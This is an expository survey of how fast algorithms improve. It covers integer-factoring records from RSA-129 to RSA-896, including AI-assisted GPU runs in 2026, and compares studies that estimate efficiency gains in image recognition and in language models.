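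The number field sieve also collects relations, but each one requires two numbers to both split into small primes. For large N, these numbers are so much smaller than the quadratic sieve's entries that this requirement is easier to meet. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, describe the stages for RSA-240, a 240-digit number. Choosing two polynomials that generate suitable numbers took 76 core-years (years of work by one processor core), and collecting 8.9 billion relations, a third of them duplicates, took 794 core-years. After merging and discarding relations, they had a system of 282 million equations. Solving it took another 83 core-years, and the final square roots took hours.

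### Records from 129 to 270 digits

Most factoring records since the 1990s are for numbers that RSA Security published as a challenge in 1991. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. RSA-768 and RSA-896 are named for their bits, and have 232 and 270 digits.

| Number | Year | Digits | Method | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 1994 | 129 | Quadratic sieve | machines of about 600 volunteers |
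| RSA-155 | 1999 | 155 | Number field sieve | |
| RSA-768 | 2009 | 232 | Number field sieve | |
| RSA-240 | 2019 | 240 | Number field sieve | about 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 2020 | 250 | Number field sieve | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 2026 | 260 | Number field sieve | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 2026 | 270 | Number field sieve | about 30 GPU-years |

In 2013 Grace put the growth of the factoring record at about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power rose ten-thousand-fold over the same period. The record's growth has since slowed. From RSA-768 to RSA-896, it grew by 38 digits in almost 17 years, or 2.3 a year.

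Even if computing power had not grown, digits per year would not measure how fast efficiency improves, because the work added by each digit depends on the method and the length of the number. Adding 5.5 digits multiplies the work by about 560 with trial division, but with the number field sieve by only about 2.2 at 130 digits and 1.7 at 250. A constant number of digits per year could therefore occur while progress in methods slows, or even stops if budgets grow fast enough.

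Grace's figures still allow a rough estimate of the rate. Suppose that the record rose from 122 to 232 digits in 20 years and that the ten-thousand-fold increase in computing is measured in operations. In theory, the quadratic sieve would have needed about 75 million times as many operations for the longer number. Better methods would then have reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7,500, or 1.56× a year, which is about as much as the added computing contributed. But in theory, the number field sieve itself saves a factor of only about 120 at 232 digits. Better programs could account for the rest, but so could terms that the theory leaves out, so the 1.56× is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

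### A gain that grows with the number

Analysts usually give the running times of the two sieves as

quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N · ln ln N))

number field sieve: exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

These formulas are heuristic, because they assume that the numbers in the sieve split into small primes as often as random numbers of the same size. They also omit lower-order terms. The important difference is the power of ln N in the exponent, which is ½ for the quadratic sieve and ⅓ for the number field sieve. Taking N as 10 to the power of the number of digits gives:

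| Digits | Quadratic sieve, operations | Number field sieve, operations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.3× |
| 130 | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3× |
| 155 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4× |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270× |
| 270 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 650× |

The number field sieve is slower than the quadratic sieve at 100 digits, but saves more than 99% of the work at 250. The yearly rate of improvement therefore also depends on the size of the number. Over the 15 years from the quadratic sieve's invention in 1981 to the number field sieve's first general record in 1996, the gain averages 1.02× a year at 130 digits, 1.10× at 155 and 1.45× at 250. Gains in textbook algorithms such as sorting also depend on problem size, and some gains in training language models may too.

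These formulas predict fairly well how computation grows within one method. *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026) describes a quadratic sieve that runs entirely on GPUs and reports factoring seven challenge numbers with it. RSA-155 took 700.6 GPU-hours, roughly 50,000 times as much as RSA-100, while the formula predicts a factor of 33,000. For the number field sieve, the formula predicts that RSA-250 takes about 2.6 times as much computation as RSA-240, and the reported totals differ by a factor of 2.7.

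Comparisons between the two methods are less reliable because each formula omits a different factor. The formulas imply that the number field sieve becomes faster at about 124 digits, but according to Januszewski and Heinrichs, this happens at about 100–110 digits in practice. If the true break-even point is 105 digits and the omitted factors stay constant, every gain in the table should be about 2.3 times larger.

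Even a test on identical hardware doesn't settle the matter at 100 digits, because it depends on which program represents the old method. On a 96-core processor, the number field sieve in the widely used package CADO-NFS factored RSA-100 in 263 seconds. The package's own quadratic sieve took 292 seconds, but YAFU, a program that specialises in the quadratic sieve, took 106. The newer method therefore has a gain of 1.1× against one reference program and 0.4× against the other. (The number field sieve was also poorly set up for a number this small. On a similar machine it finished in 174.5 seconds with only 16 threads.)

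### What better parameters and software contributed

The number field sieve's formula has stayed the same throughout the records from RSA-155 to RSA-896. It does not reflect improvements in how people run the method, and Boudot and colleagues warn that the terms it omits can easily hide such speedups. Their two computations at the 240-digit level took "significantly less" computing time than earlier records had led them to expect, which they credit to variants of the algorithm and well-chosen parameters.

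Choosing parameters is hard because the stages interact. Collecting more relations takes longer but can leave a smaller system of equations to solve. Boudot and colleagues sieved small samples, used them to generate billions of fake relations with similar statistics, and ran the later stages on the fakes to predict the size of the final system. They also checked many candidates at once for small prime factors, a technique no earlier record for a general number had used. Specialists had known of some of these ideas for years, much as CPLEX's developers found decades of unused research on integer programming.

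The clearest measurement comes from the second computation, a discrete logarithm. A discrete logarithm is the exponent that turns one given number into another when only remainders count, and a variant of the number field sieve can find it. Collecting relations for a 795-bit discrete logarithm took 25% less time than for the 768-bit record of 2016, on similar hardware. The formula implies that the larger problem should have taken 2.25 times as long, so the improvements made this stage about three times faster in three years, or roughly 1.4× a year. This measurement covers only the most expensive stage, and one pair of computations is not enough to tell whether the pace is typical.

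RSA-250 was factored within months of RSA-240. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for solving the system of equations. The team used the same software with similar parameters, so the extra computation over RSA-240 is almost entirely due to the ten additional digits.

Quadratic sieve programs kept improving after the method stopped setting records. In 2020, factoring RSA-140 with a quadratic sieve took about 6,000 core-hours. Ben Buhrow, who wrote the factoring program YAFU, later did it in 1,791 core-hours, a 3.4× improvement if the processor cores were equally fast. He went on to factor RSA-150 in 2025, using 11,664 core-hours.

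### GPUs and AI systems in 2026

The next two records both came in September 2026, more than six years after RSA-250. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, had built and run a GPU version of the number field sieve. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $400,000, and three weeks from the first prompt to the factors, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, Weis, 2026). That run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

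Both runs used the existing algorithm. The AI systems contributed engineering by moving the software to GPUs, tuning it and managing the computation. The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates that this work shortened the project four- to eightfold in calendar time. RSA-896 took 2.2 times as many GPU-years as RSA-260, close to the factor of about 2.6 that the formula predicts. Before the method was known, Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 would take three times as much computation as RSA-250, which is also in line with the formula. Core-years and GPU-years aren't comparable units, so these records can't be used to calculate an efficiency gain over 2020.

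Two results from Google in November 2026 are more plausibly algorithmic. In the first, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys, a length that current systems should no longer use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one attack that forges signatures and another that factors keys. The factoring attack targets keys in bulk, and such an attack can share part of its work among many keys. Sharing lowers the average work per key but doesn't necessarily reduce the work of factoring any single number, so the result isn't comparable with the record series, in which each computation factors one number.

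Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that DeepMind cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5. Even if the full reduction applied to a single 1024-bit number, the formula suggests it would help about as much as shortening the number by 50 bits. The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* puts the cost of factoring one such number at $30 million, which is what the formula gives when scaled up from RSA-260. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the 2048-bit keys in common use are about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, which was still the public record on 1 December.

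The second result is a proof by Google's AI system Cogentic, published on 25 November. It shows, without unproven assumptions, that any whole number can be factored in a running time of the number field sieve's type, with the exponent ⅓. The best proven result until then dated from 1992 and had the exponent ½, like the quadratic sieve (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). The paper contributed to rumours that AI had broken RSA. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, replies in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the work establishes the running time of the existing number field sieve and provides no faster way to factor. According to Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, a much-anticipated Anthropic paper of 30 November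 also left RSA intact, since it concerned newer encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers.

A survey that accepted only proven running times would record a large jump in 2026. For a 250-digit number, the number field sieve's formula gives a running time 270 times shorter than the quadratic sieve's, but people who factor numbers have had that gain since the 1990s.

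## Image recognition from retraining runs and statistical models

Unlike checking a factorization, testing whether a program recognises photographs requires a large collection that people have already labelled. The standard collection is ImageNet, released in 2009. Its most widely used version has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, plus others for testing. A network's top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its first guess is right. Its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among its five best guesses.

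In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on ImageNet, where it reached a higher accuracy than any earlier system. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, and estimated a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published results and estimated nine months.

### Retraining later networks to match AlexNet

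Hernandez and Brown used public code for AlexNet and 15 later networks. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the FLOPs per image, the number of images and the number of epochs (passes through the training set) that the network needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOPs per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, so it reduced training compute by a factor of (90 × 0.77)/(4 × 0.39), or about 44.

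The networks in the table each needed less compute than any before them.

| Network | Year | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOPs per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

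Hernandez and Brown mostly kept the default settings of PyTorch, the software library that supplied much of the code, but they changed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the network. The default schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's level at epoch 31, just after the cut. With a smoother schedule, they often reached it with two to four times less compute. That reduction equals 16 to 32 months of progress at the pace the study found.

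The two ends of the trend are also somewhat uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs. Stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44× to 30×, for a halving time of 17 months. The paper gives the time span as seven years in one place and six in another, and 44× over six years is a halving time of 13 months. The EfficientNet figures came from that network's own developers, who shortened its warm-up, an initial phase with a low learning rate, from the usual five epochs to one for a run of only four epochs.

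Hernandez and Brown think 44× is, on balance, a conservative estimate. Only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network for AlexNet's accuracy, and the retrained AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original. However, the count covers only the final training run, so it omits the compute used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

They credit the 44× to five changes, mostly on indirect evidence, because they ran only a few ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributes):

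- Sparser connections between the parts of a network gave at least 4.3×, judging by GoogLeNet.
- Batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, gave 14× in its inventors' own test at a higher accuracy.
- Matching the network's size to the target gave 2.1× in a test with the network ResNet-50.
- Automated design search gave 1.8×, judging by EfficientNet's lead over ShuffleNet.
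- Residual connections, which let information bypass some layers, have no separate figure.

The four figures multiply to about 230×, five times the measured total, so the gains must overlap or shrink at AlexNet's level.

### What a low target rewards

Small networks do well when the target accuracy is low. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which engineers designed for phones, were the most efficient networks from 2017 until EfficientNet. ResNet-50 is far more accurate than GoogLeNet when fully trained, but it cut the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of only 2.2, about half of GoogLeNet's factor. VGG-11, another influential design, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet. By this measure, efficiency did not improve between GoogLeNet in 2014 and MobileNet in 2017, although the best networks were becoming much more accurate.

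As a check, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's final top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 79.1% for the retrained AlexNet. EfficientNet-b1 reached that level about four years later with a tenth of the compute. They report that the compute needed halved every 17 months, though a tenfold reduction in four years works out to 14. Both figures are close to the AlexNet result, though the check used only one pair of networks. The similarity surprised Hernandez and Brown, who had expected the rate to depend heavily on the target accuracy.

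Hernandez and Brown also used the trend to estimate growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, and multiplying that by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. This assumes that savings measured on small networks carry over to the largest systems of 2018, most of which played games or processed language. Hernandez and Brown call this estimate speculative, and measuring against a fixed low target supports it less than the rest of their paper.

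### Translation, games and learning by trial and error

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown compared pairs of systems using published estimates of training compute. Seq2Seq, an early neural translation system, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched its English-to-French translation quality a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, using 61 times less compute.

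| Task | Systems compared | Gain | Interval | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Seq2Seq to Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 3.9× |
| Translation | GNMT to Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 9× |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 8× |
| Dota 2 (video game) | OpenAI Five to its rerun | 5× | 2 months | about 16,000× |

Shorter intervals show faster rates, as one would expect if each pair brackets a single breakthrough and leaves out the slower years around it. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the Go and Dota figures with the others, because each reflects one group's work over a short time. Another problem with the Dota figure is that the game's developers changed its rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, so part of the original compute was used to adapt to those changes.

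AlphaZero and OpenAI Five used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the scores it receives. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, examined how many samples, or steps of experience, such programs need to reach a given score. Samples are much easier to collect in a simulation than on a real robot.

| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double | Yearly multiplier |
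|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 10–18 months | 2.3× to 1.6× |
| Simulated robots, exact positions given | 5–24 months | 5.3× to 1.4× |
| Simulated robots, images only | 4–9 months | 8× to 2.5× |

These rates look similar to those for image recognition, but an algorithm that needs fewer samples doesn't necessarily need less compute. It may need fewer because it learns from each one many times. Researchers who retuned Rainbow, an algorithm from 2017, to do this made it more than ten times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games without inventing anything new. One such version used 32 times as much compute per sample, so using a tenth as many samples would still roughly triple the total compute.

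Dorner took the numbers from published training curves and could not retune the older algorithms. Most of their developers had focused on final scores rather than on using fewer samples, so some of the measured progress may reflect a change in researchers' goals. The fastest rates, which come from image-based robot tasks, are also the least reliable because those tasks date only from 2018. Dorner calculates that if one of these trends continued, a simulated walker would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

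### A formula fitted to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an earlier dataset of ImageNet results to more than a hundred models, taking at most three from any one paper and training none themselves. They excluded retrained copies of old networks, because later software might have improved them. They also excluded networks from automated design searches, because these may respond differently to more compute. This second rule would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44× trend.

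Few papers report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu usually had to estimate it. One method multiplies the FLOPs for classifying an image by the number of training images and the number of epochs, then triples the result, because learning from an image adds about twice the computation of classifying it. The other multiplies the reported training time by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization, often 30%.

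Their formula for top-1 accuracy P has one factor for compute and one for data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either compute or data limits the accuracy. With their central estimates filled in, the two quantities are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · t + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · t + 0.063 · ln(images).

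Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are multiples of what AlexNet used (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and 1.28 million images). For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual 63%.

When accuracy is high, the model is nearly an ordinary scaling law. The error is roughly A · compute^(−0.154) + B · images^(−0.063). Better algorithms reduce A by about 15% a year and B by about 2%. Ten times more compute would reduce the first term by 30%. Ho and colleagues later applied a related model to language.

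The two coefficients in C give a halving time of about eight months, because a year of progress adds as much to C (0.159) as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. The reported figure of 8.95 months is an average over many refits, each to a random resample of the dataset. The refits vary widely, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

The dataset was too small to estimate all the coefficients precisely. When Erdil and Besiroglu looked only for the best fit, about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data, so they added a penalty for large coefficients. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that each coefficient is probably close to zero. They chose the penalty's strength by testing how well the formula predicted results for models left out of the fit. Even with the penalty, very different sets of coefficients sometimes fitted almost equally well.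 The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that the rate was constant.

Unlike the chess regression by Thompson and colleagues, this formula has a separate term for time, so it can distinguish better algorithms from more compute. This distinction relies on models from the same year that used different amounts of compute. Newer models tend to be bigger, which is probably one reason the interval is wide.

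### How much came from compute, data and algorithms

Because the formula isn't a simple sum, each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added. Suppose the formula predicts 60% accuracy for an old model, 66% with a newer model's compute, 68% with the newer algorithms and 72% with both. Compute adds six points if it comes first and four if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, which average over all possible orders. In this example, compute gets five of the twelve points and algorithms get seven.

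| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, attributes about 45% of overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These shares vary considerably depending on which two models are compared. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same 1.28 million images, and compute and data mattered more once developers began using much larger datasets. More than three quarters of the algorithmic share came from better use of compute. The coefficient for better use of data is so small that it may be zero.

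These shares, such as the 45% attributed to algorithms, don't show how much progress would have happened without more compute, because algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute. In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter inferred that a halt to ever-larger training runs would at most double the time to reach a given level of AI, because algorithms would keep improving. Another objected that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would also stall if compute stopped growing. The first replied that such experiments are mostly small and could continue. The study can't settle this because it counts only the compute used in each model's final training run.

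### Why one rate is nearly twice the other

The gap between 9 and 16 months may be due to chance, since 16 is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. They still offer two explanations for it, but neither is very convincing.

Their main one is that Hernandez and Brown chose an easy target. To show how much the target matters, they calculate halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Halving time |
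|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Even at a target of 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, the halving time is less than half the 16-month figure, so the low target can't explain the gap.

The extreme figure at the bottom comes from a ceiling in the formula. With 1.28 million images, accuracy in 2012 could not exceed σ(1.783), or 86%, however much compute a developer used. The ceiling rises slowly and passes 88% only around 2023, so no amount of compute is enough to reach 88% until then, and the compute required falls from infinity very quickly just afterwards. The ceiling rises only because of the coefficient for better use of data, which may be zero. If it is zero, the halving time is about eight months at every target. Old networks do hit limits that compute can't overcome, but this table is weak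 evidence for how much that affects the measured rate.

The second explanation is that retrained old networks benefit from modern software libraries, so retraining understates progress. But faster libraries mostly save time, and both studies count FLOPs. Libraries could still have affected Erdil and Besiroglu's data where they estimated compute from training times. If chip utilization rose over the years while they assumed a constant 30%, they underestimated the compute of newer models and overstated algorithmic progress.

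A more likely reason is that the studies count different improvements. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks with the same standard recipe, so they mainly measured improvements in network design. Published models also benefited from better training recipes and more careful tuning, and the time term in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes all of these gains. It would also include any gains from tuning models to ImageNet in ways that don't help with other photographs.

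The studies also define "data" differently, which makes their findings look more contradictory than they are. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training set than AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown call this data efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu measure data by the number of different images, so under their definition the same saving counts as better use of compute.

Neither study can show whether the gain depends on scale. Hernandez and Brown measured it at essentially one level of accuracy, and Erdil and Besiroglu gave compute the same exponent in every year, so in their model better use of compute helps small and large training runs equally. Some evidence suggests that the gain does depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy updated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques cut its error by more than half with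 no extra data or compute, but a miniature vision transformer, the type of network behind ViT-e, did poorly with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues found clearer signs of scale dependence in language models.

### Still the current figures in 2026

No new yearly rate for image recognition seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) both use the 16-month figure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses the nine-month one. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no estimate for images in its entries from August 2025 to September 2026. Research on measuring progress has largely moved to language models, so the image figures describe roughly the decade after AlexNet.

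Researchers still compare the efficiency of image networks at a single point in time. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) trained seven designs on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the electricity used. Versions of EfficientNet, from 2019, offered the best balance of accuracy and energy. The vision transformers, a newer design, used the most energy for their size and were the least accurate, which Cortes and colleagues attribute to their need for large amounts of data. On a training set this small, switching to the newer design would have looked like a decline in efficiency.

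## Language model estimates from published results

Ho and colleagues, a team that included Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the method used for images to text, fitting a formula to the published results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated a halving time of about eight months, often rounded to 3× a year. Like the nine-month figure for images, this is an observational estimate, meaning the analysts inferred it from the results of different models without training new ones. Later observational estimates range from under 3× to about 60× a year, and much of that spread comes from how analysts handled a small amount of data.

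### A scaling law that includes time

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 20 means they are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, or about 3.0 in this example.

Ho and colleagues used perplexities on three old and widely used collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank. They gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, amount of training data and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that the formula needs. They kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

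The formula builds on a scaling law that a DeepMind team published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially as methods improve:

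N_eff = N · e^(g·t), D_eff = D · e^(h·t),

where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the halving time is ln 2/(g + h) years. If better methods doubled the value of each token every 12 months and of each parameter every 24 months, for example, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

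In the fitted formula, almost all of the gain comes from better use of data and almost none from parameters. Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this split, while the overall rate of improvement was much more stable.

### Ninety formulas and two intervals

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They compared them by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred version gives each of the three text collections its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. It sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

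Some of the other versions let the exponents change over time, so that the efficiency gain depends on the scale of training. They predicted the missing results about as well as the preferred formula, accounting for 88–91% of the variation. The data therefore can't show whether new methods help small and large training runs equally, as the preferred formula assumes.

The paper exists as a preprint and as a later version for the NeurIPS conference, and the published interval widened considerably between the two.

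| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3–11.3) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (interval 1.7–22.5) |
| Abstract | 8 months (95% interval 5–14) | 8 months (90% interval 2–22) |

A 90% interval should normally be narrower than a 95% one. The interval seems to have widened mainly because the preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred formula, while the conference abstract gives the one for the pooled formulas. The pooled interval is labeled 95% in the conference paper's text and 90% in its abstract. According to Epoch AI, updated data also widened the interval.

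The preprint's interval, as a yearly multiplier, is 1.8× to 5.3×, and the conference version's is 1.5× to 64×. The wider interval is the better guide because the preferred formula's predictions are barely better than those of the alternatives, though Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the interval's fastest rates.

### Gains that nobody has observed

A halving time of 7.5 months compounds to a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues note that researchers in 2014 didn't train language models with enormous amounts of compute, so no old model exists that a modern one could match with a 10,000th of the compute. They also doubt that all the newer methods would work on very small models.

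Over the same nine years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, as the image study did, and attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The share from algorithms fell over time. For example, better use of data accounts for 44% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 5% of the improvement between an early transformer in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019.

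Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer to their model and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They estimate that the Chinchilla scaling law, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and data, was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress.

The dataset doesn't allow much finer estimates. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula without transformers, the 90% interval for the doubling time of effective compute ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, so the refit didn't establish that the other designs had improved. They also compared rates of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the rate hardly differed around the other dates.

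### Do developers with more compute also have better methods?

The formula assumes that all models published on the same date have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers are always ahead of others. Developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so the quality of their methods is probably related to how much compute and data they use. If it were unrelated, the differences between developers would only add noise.

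The resulting error can go in either direction. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the formula attributes their whole advantage to data, and progress over time looks slower than it was. But if a developer with better methods decides that a modest training run is enough to beat its competitors, large runs look less useful than they are, and progress over time looks faster than it was.

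Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and a true gain of 1.57× a year. The estimated gain was 1.18× when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 2.5× when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

To judge which case applies, Whitfill compares two values of the exponent β, which describes how quickly loss falls as data grow. Experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated growth rate of efficiency is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. Correcting for this would divide the logarithm of the yearly multiplier by nine, so 2.8× a year would become 1.12×, and an eight-month halving time would become six years.

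The factor of nine is weak evidence, however, because the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent describes only the removable part of the loss, which is the part above the floor E. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the total loss. If the removable part is a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 for that part corresponds to about 0.037 for the total. The yearly improvement in the total loss shrinks by the same factor, so its ratio to the exponent stays about the same, and that ratio determines the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues also report that including a floor makes little difference to their halving times.

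Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass and says that the exponents could differ for many reasons. The general objection is much better supported than the specific number. Ho and colleagues concede that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Refining the formula can't fully solve that problem without experiments or better data.

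### Many benchmarks on one scale

Perplexity on Wikipedia text reveals little about whether a model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Benchmarks for such skills exist, but models often reach the top of the scale within a year or two, too soon to measure a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

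score = σ(a · (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function from the image study. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65.

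The next step separates compute from everything else:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b.

In this model, k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Models of different sizes trained with the same recipe should have the same b, so the slope of capability against compute within such a family gives k. The average k across three generations of Meta's openly available Llama models was 0.168. Using this value, Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated b for the most capable models of their time and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.

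To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by a factor G such that k · ln G = 0.297. The yearly gain is therefore

G = exp(Δb/k) = exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6.

The result varies a good deal with the family that supplies k.

| Family used for k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
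| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

The rounded inputs for Llama 3.1 would give 28×, which shows how sensitive the exponential is to small differences. A smaller k raises the estimate both by leaving more of the improvement for b to explain and by increasing the compute needed to match each unit of b. Each k is estimated from only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it.

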